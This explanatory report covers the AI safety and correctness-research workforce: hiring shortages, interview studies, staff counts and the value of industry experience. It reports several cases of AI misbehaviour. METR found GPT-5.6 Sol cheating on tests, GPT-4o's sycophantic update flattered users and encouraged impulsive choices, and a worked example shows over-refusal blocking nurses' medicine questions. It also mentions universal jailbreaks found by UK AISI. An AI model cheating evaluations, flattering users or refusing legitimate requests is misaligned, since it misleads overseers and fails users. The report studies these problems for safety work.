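# The workforce for AI safety and correctness research: why experienced engineers and people who link domain experts with machine-learning researchers are scarce

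## The work, the roles and what employers cannot find

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial-intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run them. Correctness research is a related field that uses testing, measurement or mathematical proof to show that a system meets its requirements. A requirement is a testable statement of what the system must do.

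Many organisations that do this work say they cannot hire enough engineers with years of industry experience, or enough people who can work with both machine-learning researchers and domain experts. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI models. Domain experts, such as doctors, pilots and security specialists, know the field in which a model will operate. A linking role is a job that consists largely of passing needs, knowledge and data between these two groups. Job adverts rarely use the term. People in these roles have titles like research manager, programme manager or policy lead, which is one reason they are hard to count.

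### Where the work happens

The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have teams for it. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test the companies' models from outside. Government AI institutes do too, and the best known is the UK AI Security Institute. University groups develop methods and train doctoral students.

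Correctness research has a longer history in safety-critical industries, where system failures can kill or injure people. Makers of aircraft software have long had to link every requirement to the code that meets it and to the test that checks the code. Machine learning disrupts this method because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of having a programmer write it line by line. An engineer who wants to show that such a system is correct therefore has to examine the examples as well as the code, and needs someone who can tell good examples from bad ones, such as a radiologist for scans or a pilot for cockpit warnings.

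Paid AI safety jobs are concentrated in a few cities, such as San Francisco, Washington and London, where people can make a good living from the work. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that graduates in China who are concerned about AI find an underfunded doctoral track or one of a handful of positions, and attributes this more to a lack of independent funding than to a lack of concern.

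LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that employers' demand for AI safety staff had risen 91% in a year, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's article *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*. The figure covers policy work and product safeguards as well as research, so it is only a rough guide to the market for researchers. Job adverts combine science and engineering. Anthropic wants research engineers and scientists for alignment, the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. One of its sample projects is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the existing defences hold up. LinkedIn also found that demand for specialists who work inside a client company and fit AI systems to its business had grown 226%. This is effectively a linking role that serves ordinary businesses.

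### One test, from the question to the published result

An evaluator may want to know whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help, but that question is too vague to test as it stands.

A security specialist, the domain expert in this case, can judge which of a model's abilities would matter to an attacker. Reciting known software flaws would add little, since attackers can look those up. A model that can get from one employee's stolen password to control of the whole network would help much more, because this normally takes skill and patience, and few attackers have both.

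Someone in a linking role then turns this judgement into a requirement. For example, the model might have to open a particular file on a server that an ordinary user has no right to enter, given that user's password, no hints and a fixed amount of computing time. Writing such a requirement well takes knowledge of both security and machine learning. Someone who knows too little about security may choose a network that no real company would run, while someone who knows too little about machine learning may choose a puzzle whose solution is on the public internet, so that the model can pass from memory. The same person usually finds more specialists to attempt the task, so that the team can compare the model's performance with theirs, and agrees with them on what counts as partial success. All this is data work, which means deciding what data the team needs, collecting and labelling them with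 people who understand them, then checking and documenting them.

Next a research engineer builds the test. It needs a simulated company network, sealed off from the real internet, and a program that lets the model issue commands and read the replies. The network must reset after every attempt, many attempts must run at once, and every command must be logged. Most of this is engineering that people learn by maintaining production systems, meaning software that real users depend on, and little of it is machine learning. Mistakes can also be hard to spot. If a simulated server crashes halfway through an attempt and nobody notices, the log looks as if the model failed, and the team may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

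The researcher designs the experiment and decides what conclusions the results support. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, an evaluator who runs ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), while an attacker who makes fifty has a 92% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above about 26%. The researcher also has to vary the model's instructions and tools to find its best performance, since a real attacker would do the same.

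Then the security specialist comes back to read the logs. This step has become harder to skip. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, METR said that the model cheated more than any other public model METR had assessed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. A model that cheats may reach the file through a flaw in the test without breaking into anything, and it may take someone who knows how real break-ins work to spot the difference.

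Publishing the findings is also linking work, because company engineers need enough detail to fix what the team found, officials need to know how serious it is, and the public version must leave out whatever would help an attacker. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, the UK AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and within hours found universal ones for the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the US government on the model's cyber risks, which left little time for anyone to learn the job.

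In a small organisation one person may do three of these jobs, but it is still useful to separate them because doing so shows what goes wrong when one is left unfilled. Without an experienced engineer, the test does not run or gives misleading results. If nobody fills the linking role, the test still runs but may measure something that no specialist cares about.

A correctness project needs the same people in different proportions. For software that marks possible tumours on scans, the requirement might be a maximum share of cancers missed, measured against the agreed reading of several radiologists. The computing is easier than it is for a simulated network. Most of the effort goes into the labels, which involves choosing the radiologists and patients and deciding what to do when two good doctors disagree.

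### What employers wanted in 2024

Much of the public evidence on hiring in AI safety comes from one organisation, MATS (formerly short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs a paid, fixed-term fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts for MATS, for between half an hour and two hours each. They wanted to check a claim often repeated in the field, that AI safety lacked research leaders above all. They found it partly true, and mainly of mid-sized organisations.

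They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who join theory to experiment and start new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run studies in quick succession and learn from each. Amplifiers know enough of the science to be useful as researchers but excel at communication and at managing people and projects. Of the three, Amplifiers come closest to the role of linking domain experts with machine-learning researchers. Connectors, despite their name, link ideas, and their work doesn't especially involve experts such as doctors or security specialists.

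What employers wanted depended mostly on their size, as this ranking by yams and colleagues has it:

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

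Most small organisations had grown up around one founder's idea and did not need a second visionary. Their founders could usually manage a handful of colleagues, but the need for Amplifiers became strong as an organisation approached about 20 people. Frontier companies wanted people to clear a backlog of experiments, and nearly every post required very strong software development skills. Many developers risk being overwhelmed when they first work in a codebase the size of a frontier company's.

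yams and colleagues made an observation about Amplifiers that matters for the whole question. People with good management and communication skills are plentiful in the general workforce, and AI safety organisations often succeed in hiring them with little prior exposure to the field. Yet too few were arriving to meet demand. If that is right, the missing people exist, and the thing to explain is why they do not come, or why nobody takes them on.

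Two objections appeared under the published findings. A reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, because the answer will be low whatever the field requires. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, said that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire. They were hard to find because the team wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, had managed people and was enthusiastic about its research programme. The team also thought that the interviews understated the importance of research engineers, without whom one of its best-known papers would have been impossible. MATS replied that research engineers are largely Iterators under another title, and that one good manager makes room for five to ten more hires. If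 so, an organisation needs few managers, but for each one it cannot find, it also goes without several other hires.

### What had changed by the end of 2025

In the last quarter of 2025 MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews, all conducted by John Teichman. He spoke mostly with team leads, founders and hiring managers, and included some policy organisations. The shortage of senior people had become the central problem. Many talented juniors were arriving, but technical organisations could not absorb them because each senior researcher can guide only so many newcomers well. Supervision capacity therefore limited hiring even where there was money for more salaries.

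Much of the hiring behaviour that outsiders complain about follows from the shortage of supervision. An organisation with no time to train anybody looks for people who can set their own direction and contribute at once. It also tries to avoid weak hires, because they use up the little supervision available. So it relies on the best evidence it can get, which is having worked with the candidate or the word of a trusted colleague who has. Interviewees rated this above credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors call all their students brilliant. Fellowships help people get jobs largely because a mentor can watch them work for months.

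The explanation is coherent but does not fit every employer. Some large, established organisations told Teichman that they had the capacity to take on more people but that internal headcount rules stopped them.

According to Teichman, technical safety research and production implementation are separate jobs at the frontier companies. Researchers try out ideas for making a model safer, and implementation engineers build the promising ones into systems that millions of people use. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS says that nobody can study this work from outside a frontier company, and that it takes senior software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. The companies mostly fill these posts from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems. Fellowship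 graduates have a better chance on the research side, especially with a specialism such as evaluating language models.

That finding makes the complaint about a shortage of engineers much more specific. Nearly all the people ready to do implementation work are already employed at a few companies. A non-profit that wants someone with similar skills has to persuade one of them to leave, or settle for someone who learned on comparable systems elsewhere.

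Some teams at frontier companies said that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years and that AI agents now built entire features on their own. Senior engineers gained far more from AI coding tools than juniors did, because they notice when generated code is poorly designed and send it back with corrections. Juniors often accepted poorly designed code, which accumulated until somebody had to rewrite it. Teichman took this as a sign that automation may raise the level of skill people need instead of lowering it. Within two to five years, employers expected to want fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with judgement about what to build and which results to believe. These are impressions from late 2025, and the tools have changed since.

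MATS said it had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, but it thought the three types were still sound. Employers still mostly wanted Iterators, and MATS said companies now wanted those with exceptional research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance. Interviewees called this skill essential and hard to teach. MATS now described Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. A majority of the technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, both for projects that span several organisations and for turning technical results into action, especially in policy.

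In policy roles, the gap was knowledge of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how rules are made. People pick up much of this only by working in government, along with a sense of timing and the patience to accept partial success. The job is largely explaining technical matters, in meetings and memos, to people without technical training. Like the people who link domain experts with machine-learning researchers, policy staff link researchers with officials.

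Employers also told Teichman what would help. Some found a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, and would give up the research output to screen four or five times as many candidates. Employers asked for structured evaluations from mentors they know, for fellowships in which people work together on large codebases as engineers in companies do, and for policy fellows to spend their time inside congressional offices and agencies. Each of these changes would make candidates easier to judge or give them some of the missing experience, but none would directly add senior supervisors for at least some years.

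### A second set of hiring managers, and how far to trust either

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke with more than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations. They struggled to find people who could own and lead a piece of work from the start and who cared about the risks. BlueDot's write-up describes an example engineer who has made sound design decisions about databases and large codebases, has shipped good code at a big technology company or a fast-moving start-up, and can help a junior colleague solve a difficult bug. Its example policy lead has worked directly with government and has a record of turning complicated research into clear memos. Few people have five years of experience in AI safety, so employers accept a strong record from elsewhere if the candidate can explain why the work matters. These organisations have fewer than 50 people and cannot match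 the salaries of big technology companies.

According to BlueDot's description of the engineer, even someone who manages nobody should be able to turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting. An engineer who can do that is already doing part of the linking role. The two scarce groups therefore overlap, and some employers may be looking for one person to fill both roles, which would make the search harder than either shortage alone.

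All this evidence has the same weaknesses. yams and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity and published a distilled consensus, so a reader cannot tell whether a view came from a company of thousands or a group of five. Teichman called the later findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations according to its own understanding of the field, and it talked to few people in policy. Such a sample overrepresents employers who already know MATS, who are likely to think well of fellowships and of references from people they trust. MATS also runs a fellowship, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are reasons to put less weight on the parts that recommend training programmes than on the parts that don't flatter the organisation reporting them, such as the remark that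 fellowship graduates stand little chance of getting implementation jobs.

No one counted vacancies either. An employer who says "We cannot find senior people" may mean that a post stood empty for a year, or that they would have liked a better candidate than the one they hired. Still, the shortage of experienced engineers and supervisors is hard to dismiss, because the evidence from 2024 and late 2025 agrees with BlueDot's conversations. The evidence for a shortage in linking roles is weaker. Interviewees talked about links between researchers and managers, or between researchers and officials, but said little about doctors, pilots or the other domain experts on whom correctness research depends. The employers in the sample were AI safety organisations and their funders, not hospitals or aircraft makers.

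### How many people do this work

No frontier company publishes the size of its safety staff. Olson (2026) asked the companies for figures for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. They declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. According to the column's reprint in the Indian newspaper Mint, Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (a little over 3%).

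The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people whose work concerned safety. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts, all of which raises the figure. But the count misses staff who leave no public trace of what they do, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

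OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to offer a better one. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection. It said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the 119 people Glass.ai had found there fell well short of the number whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is self-serving, but it is plausible. The implementation engineers whom Teichman described may well work in product teams under ordinary engineering titles, and a search of public profiles would miss many of them. These engineers are also among the hardest people to hire, so the best available count of safety staff is probably least reliable where the shortage is supposed to be worst. The companies could quickly settle the matter by releasing their own figures.

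The fullest public estimate of the field's size, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. For the 2025 estimate, the author listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. By this method, the technical workforce has grown about 21% a year since 2010.

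The count covers the staff of organisations known for AI safety, not everyone working on the subject and not only those who do, as people at some of the organisations pointed out. It listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where an insider estimated that about 18 did technical work. It listed 25 at a Cambridge research centre, where perhaps a quarter worked on the relevant risks. Chinese groups were largely missing. The figures for frontier companies also look too low. The count gave Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, while Glass.ai gave it 119 half a year later, a gap due more to definitions than to growth. Using Glass.ai's figures for the companies brings the total to nearly 1,400. A total between 1,000 and 2,000 seems reasonable for that period, and the number will have risen since.

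A better count may come from MATS, which paid a contractor to map every organisation in the field in the spring of 2026, with a formal report to follow. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's personal account, explains why a precise count is difficult. Some people hold senior positions at several organisations, often because a funder has joined the boards of the groups it pays for, and a careless count includes them each time, while contractors are not listed anywhere. One programme for young researchers spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI and the rest on climate, pandemics and global health, so there is no good way to say how many AI safety workers it employs.

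These figures leave out correctness research in medicine, aviation and other safety-critical industries, where the people who check machine-learning systems are probably classified as quality engineers or clinical staff. They also don't separate senior people from junior ones, so they don't show how many could supervise others.

People explain the shortage in five ways. The first is that the skills come only from years of work on production systems in industry, not from a course or fellowship. The second is that research careers give too little credit for data work, which takes up much of the job of linking domain experts with machine-learning researchers, so capable people avoid these roles. The third is that machine-learning researchers, engineers and domain experts are trained separately, which leaves hardly anyone fluent in two of the fields. The fourth is that other employers want the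 same people and pay them more. The fifth is that capable applicants already exist, but employers turn them away.

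## The view that the skills come only from industry

On this view, experienced engineers are scarce because they need years of experience that only companies whose software people depend on can provide. A university can teach programming, statistics and how neural networks work, but it cannot put a student in charge of a system that millions of people use. An employer who needs such an engineer today therefore depends on people having started this work five or ten years ago, which money spent this year cannot change.

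### What production work teaches

A student usually writes a program of a few hundred or a few thousand lines, understands all of it, hands it in and never opens it again. By 2021, the software for running experiments on a large language model already had hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines. Nobody can keep that much code in mind, so engineers learn to work in programs they mostly haven't read. They follow a single request through the system, find out who last changed a file and why, and judge which parts they can safely ignore.

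They also learn that other people's programs rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Suppose an engineer tidies the format of a log file, and a billing program that reads the old format stops charging customers. The tidied code was correct and would have earned full marks at a university. Someone who has caused an accident like this will look for hidden connections before making the next change. Neural networks make the problem worse, because the same numbers inside the model produce all of its behaviour. Training a model to refuse requests about explosives may also alter how it answers chemistry homework, and there is no line of code that shows the connection.

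A system that keeps running but gives slightly worse answers is harder to notice than a crashed server, so somebody has to decide in advance which numbers to watch and how far each may move before an alarm goes off. If it goes off too often, people learn to ignore it. When something fails, the engineer on duty restores the service first and looks for the cause afterwards, which goes against the habits of people trained to understand a problem before acting on it. Engineers do all this under a deadline, with a limited computing budget and colleagues who disagree, so they also need to judge which work to leave undone.

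The best argument that these skills take years to learn is that the chances to learn them come slowly. A design mistake may cause no trouble until the system has ten times as many users. If a team has two serious failures a year, an engineer needs five years on it to see ten of them. A ten-week course can describe such failures, but it ends long before the students' own designs go wrong.

Some evidence from computer security suggests that academic software falls short of production standards. In *Bridging the Gap*, Wan, Saxe and colleagues (2024) examined why companies rarely use the AI models that academics build to find security flaws in code. The paper draws mostly on its authors' own experience, and four of the seven worked at Meta. It cites a review of 55 papers on such models. Only about a quarter of those papers came with a publicly available tool, and of the available tools, more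 than half had incomplete documentation and 27% did not work. These shortcomings may reflect what universities reward as much as what their researchers can do, since few academics advance their careers by maintaining a tool after the paper is out.

### Making a model refuse more harmful requests

Suppose an imaginary assistant receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. It now refuses 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. A researcher has found a way to train it to refuse 95% of the harmful requests, but it would then wrongly refuse 1% of the harmless ones.

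The researcher tested both versions on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the new one looks like a bargain. An experienced engineer would first redo the sum with the mixture of requests that real users send:

| | Researcher's test set | One day of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Additional harmful requests refused | 50 | 5,000 |
| Additional harmless requests refused | 5 | 499,500 |

In the test, the change stopped ten harmful requests for every harmless one it blocked, but in real use it would block about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. Wan and colleagues describe the same problem in their field, where academics often test on equal numbers of flawed and sound programs although sound code is far more common. They think a company is unlikely to adopt a tool that raises ten false alarms for each moderate flaw it finds.

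Blocking a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one may still be acceptable if the 5,000 harmful requests are about making weapons, but it certainly isn't if most of them are for rude jokes. So the engineer checks what they are, and then checks which harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests concern medicines, and that the model now refuses 16% of these instead of 1%. That accounts for 299,700 of the 499,500 additional wrong refusals a day, and many of the people affected will be nurses and carers asking about dangerous doses. The researcher adds examples of legitimate medical questions to the training data, which reduces the refusal rate for harmless medicine requests to 2%. The change now blocks about 220,000 additional harmless requests a day and still stops the 5,000 harmful ones, a ratio of 44 to one.

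The engineer also asks whether the model is the right place for the change. If most of the harmful requests are of one kind, a separate filter in front of the model might catch them, and the team could switch it off in seconds if it caused problems. If the change has to go into the model, the engineer runs the full set of tests for coding, mathematics and following instructions, because training may have damaged something unrelated. The engineer then repeats the tests with every other change due for release that week included. Next, the engineer replays yesterday's requests through the new version without showing users the results.

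The new version goes to 1% of users only after that. They send a million requests a day, and wrong refusals should rise from 0.5% to about 0.72%, a difference the team can see within an hour. The drop in harmful answers is much harder to see. The old version gives a harmful answer to about one request in 10,000 and the new version to about one in 20,000, so a person reading conversations at random could work for weeks without telling the two versions apart. The engineer needs a way to pick out suspicious conversations, perhaps with a second model, and people to read them. A team that tracks only wrong refusals will see them increase but miss the drop in harmful answers, so it may withdraw a change that works.

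Before the trial starts, the engineer writes down the conditions that would end it. If wrong refusals rise above 0.8%, for example, whoever is on duty restores the old version without needing permission. If nothing goes wrong, the new version goes to 10% of users, then half, then everyone.

A capable graduate could follow these steps from a checklist. Defenders of the industry view would answer that writing the checklist takes experience, and that the next change will need a different one.

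### When OpenAI's checks missed a fault

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, behavior known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company releases model updates. The new version first goes through automatic tests of its abilities. Experienced staff then talk to it, other staff run safety tests, and a small number of users try it.

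The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

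The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The comparison supports the industry view, because OpenAI handled a fault in a model's personality with methods that engineers had developed for crashed servers.

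It is less clear that more years in industry would have prevented the mistake. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed its written guidelines for the model's behaviour. Their experience was with this kind of model, and nobody could have gained much of it elsewhere. They also noticed the problem, but the company overruled them. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over worries about behaviour even when the numbers look good, which gives more weight to experienced people without requiring the company to hire more of them.

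### The call for engineers in 2021

The shortage of engineers in AI safety goes back to the first large language models. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people in the field could do little more than predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. Afterwards they could run experiments, but few had learned to work with software at the necessary scale.

In 2021, the year former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, an employee of the company published an appeal to software engineers. The employee wrote that a lack of great engineers was holding back safety work at Anthropic and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Anyone who could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work should apply at once. The employee added that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety. Experience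 with programs that run across many computers and the ability to read research papers were welcome but not essential.

The appeal only partly supports the industry view. Its test measures what people can do, wherever they learned it, and the recruit who most excited Anthropic's staff was an engineer who built computing clusters for academics as a hobby. However, the author postponed a planned companion piece on how to reach the required standard because the subject proved much harder than expected.

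The appeal also addressed a misunderstanding that made the field lose applicants. Many engineers believed that researchers invent things and engineers clean up after them, so they applied for research posts, where interviewers judged them on their weaker skills. Anthropic had no firm line between the two roles. One of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting the protocol its programs use to call one another, and some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying how models learned.

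By late 2025, MATS reported that frontier companies filled implementation posts mostly from their own engineering staff, probably because the models have become products. When Anthropic used its models only for research, a bad change spoiled an experiment, but now it can reach customers the same day. The case for industry experience is therefore stronger for implementation work than it was in 2021. It may be weaker for experiments, because AI agents can now write many of the features that the author's test required.

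### What degrees cover

For *AI Education in a Mirror*, Akgun and Hosseini (2025) interviewed 14 AI experts, for about an hour each, about the hardest problems of their careers. Eight came from industry, including online shopping, social media and pharmaceuticals, and six were tenured professors. All had at least ten years of relevant experience. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, first separately and then together.

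Both groups complained that data were scarce, poor or lopsided, but their other answers differed. People from industry talked about misleading feedback from users, new kinds of fraud that past data could not reveal, changing demands from managers, and wrong assumptions about what customers would do. One had worked on a system that recommended prices. When a user ignored a recommendation, the team couldn't tell whether the price was bad or the user had other plans. The professors talked more about theoretical assumptions that fail in practice, a lack of computing power and the difficulty of finding general principles.

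These answers fit the industry view, since the problems that only the industry group raised mostly arise once a system has users. But the study included only 14 interviews, and it recorded what experts find hard, not where they learned to cope with it. The professors also struggled with large systems and with adapting models to real conditions, so academics face more practical problems than the industry view implies. Akgun and Hosseini recommend more software engineering in AI degrees, but accept that degrees have other purposes, such as teaching critical thinking and ethical reasoning.

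A comparison of course contents with job adverts gives the view less support. In *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK*, Jaiswal, Kuzminykh and Modgil (2024) compared 158 British adverts for AI jobs, posted on LinkedIn between December 2023 and February 2024, with descriptions of AI courses at 30 highly ranked universities. They extracted the most common phrases and used a program to sort them into 12 categories of skill. Technical skills in programming and machine learning made up 72.2% of what employers asked for and 71.4% of what universities offered. Data science, however, was about twice as prominent in the adverts as in the courses, and the gap in mathematics and statistics was larger still. Knowledge of a particular industry was slightly more prominent in the courses, apparently because employers expect people to learn it on the job.

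If degrees mainly lacked production skills, one might expect a gap in programming, but the method could hardly have found one because it counts phrases. An employer who asks for Python may mean five years of keeping a payment system running, while a university that lists Python may mean one term of exercises, and the two count as a match. Jaiswal and colleagues call the step from university projects to the amounts of data that companies handle a big jump. They expect graduates with a good general understanding to make it quickly, but they did not follow any graduates to find out. The gap in mathematics is also doubtful, because an AI degree that taught little mathematics would be strange. Universities may describe the mathematics they teach in different words from those employers use.

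### Whether experience predicts performance

Neither study compared newcomers and experienced engineers on the same task. Dieste, Aranda and colleagues ran a closer comparison in *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*. In ten experiments at four companies and three universities, 115 programmers wrote code for two set problems, working in small steps and testing each piece after writing it. Years of programming in industry made no difference to code quality or productivity. Programming experience from university tended to help, and so did familiarity with the testing tools. Dieste and colleagues say this is probably because people improve when they practise with the aim of getting better, and most daily work is routine.

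That counts against the idea that time in industry improves programmers in general. It counts less against the strongest form of the view, because small exercises don't test whether someone can find their way around a million lines of code or stay calm during an outage.

Psychologists have asked the same question about work of all kinds. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 81 samples of workers. It covered only experience gained before joining the employer, which is what a hiring manager sees on a CV. The correlation between this experience and later job performance was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one (44 samples, 11,785 people). The correlation was 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with whether people left the employer.

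One objection is that years of service are a poor measure of experience. Two engineers may each have spent five years at a bank, one rebuilding its payment system and the other making cosmetic changes to its interface. The researchers largely agree. They point out on the London School of Economics business blog that having held a job does not show that someone did it well, and that the same job title can mean different work at different companies. Van Iddekinge told his university's press office, in *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), that employers shouldn't ignore experience but should find better ways to measure it.

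An older analysis supports the reply. *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quinones, Ford and Teachout, 2001) combined 22 studies covering 25,911 people and grouped them by how they measured experience. The correlation with performance was 0.43 when researchers counted how often people had done a task (for example, engine repairs by army mechanics) and 0.27 when they measured time. Experience of a specific task also predicted performance better (0.41) than time or other experience in an organisation as a whole (0.16).

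*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the main methods of choosing staff. Tests of job knowledge, samples of the actual work and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers comparable questions, all predicted performance far better than years of experience, so an employer could use them instead. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher also performs better. This assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

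| Measure | Source | Correlation with performance | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience before hiring, all measures | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.06 | 52% |
| Experience before hiring, relevant work | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |
| Years of job experience | Sackett and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |
| Experience measured as time | Quinones and colleagues | 0.27 | 59% |
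| Sample of the work | Sackett and colleagues | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of job knowledge | Sackett and colleagues | 0.40 | 63% |
| Structured interview | Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 64% |
| Number of times someone has done a task | Quinones and colleagues | 0.43 | 64% |

The second row is a problem for the reply. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience of tasks, jobs or occupations relevant to the new post predicted performance hardly any better than experience in general. The high figure from Quinones and colleagues comes from only about five of their 44 correlations, and much of their evidence concerns experience that people had gained in the job they were already doing, which an employer choosing between strangers cannot measure.

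There are also two reasons not to read too much into the 0.06. First, the samples include only people who were hired. A manager who hires someone with little experience has usually seen other strengths in them, which hides part of any advantage experience gives. Second, the average covers very different kinds of work. Judging by the spread that Sackett and colleagues report, the correlation for years of experience would exceed 0.2 in about one setting in ten. Production engineering may be one of these settings, but nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety.

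Van Iddekinge and colleagues found one exception, which was that earlier experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, although few studies had tested this. The exception matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because a small evaluator whose senior staff have no time to supervise anyone needs new hires to do well in their first few months. Such an evaluator may be right to prefer an experienced engineer even if a bright graduate would catch up within two years.

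The software research closest to production work suggests why experience can matter a great deal on the job yet predict so little at hiring. Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007), in *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, analysed more than 14 years of records from one large telecommunications product. When developers made changes alone, experience of the same system raised productivity most. When groups made changes, experience of related systems played a larger part. Experience of unrelated systems helped least in both cases.

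Engineers learn from years of production work, but much of what they learn is specific to the system they work on, so it loses some of its value when they change employers. This fits the frontier companies' habit of filling implementation posts from within. It also means that a non-profit evaluator gains less than it might expect from requiring ten years in industry. Two years of running large experiments on language models may be more useful to it than ten years of work on a bank's website, and a few weeks of paid trial work on its own code would be a better guide to a candidate's ability than years of experience.

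## The view that data work earns too little credit

Time in industry may explain why engineers are scarce, but it does little to explain the shortage of people who link domain experts with machine-learning researchers. Much of that job is data work, which, on the second view, capable researchers avoid because developing new models does more for their careers. If this is right, plenty of people could do the job, and conferences, universities and companies could attract them by giving data work more credit.

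### Data work, step by step

Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, asked 19 machine-learning practitioners, most of them in industry, how they build datasets. They sorted the answers into 14 tasks, from defining the product's purpose to maintaining it once people use it. All 19 said they go back and forth between these tasks and rarely finish one for good.

A team building a program to pick out the patient messages that a clinic's doctor should see the same day first has to choose what to measure. If 95% of messages can wait, a program that marks them all as "can wait" is right 95% of the time but misses every urgent one. A doctor knows that missing a heart attack is far worse than offering a needless appointment. Someone who knows machine learning can turn that into a measure, such as the share of urgent messages missed when the program may raise no more than ten false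 alarms a day. An engineer whose team looked for faults in factory products told Cha and colleagues that the team concentrated on missed faults for the same reason.

Next the team needs people who can judge the messages. An emergency doctor, a family doctor and the nurse who answers the clinic's phone know different things, and a job title doesn't show who judges messages well. For *Xpertbench* (2026), which tests AI models on expert-level tasks, every recruit had at least three years of practical experience, took an exam in their field and then did a trial task under the real instructions. Writing the instructions takes knowledge of what the model will do with the answers, in addition to the knowledge of the field needed to write the exam.

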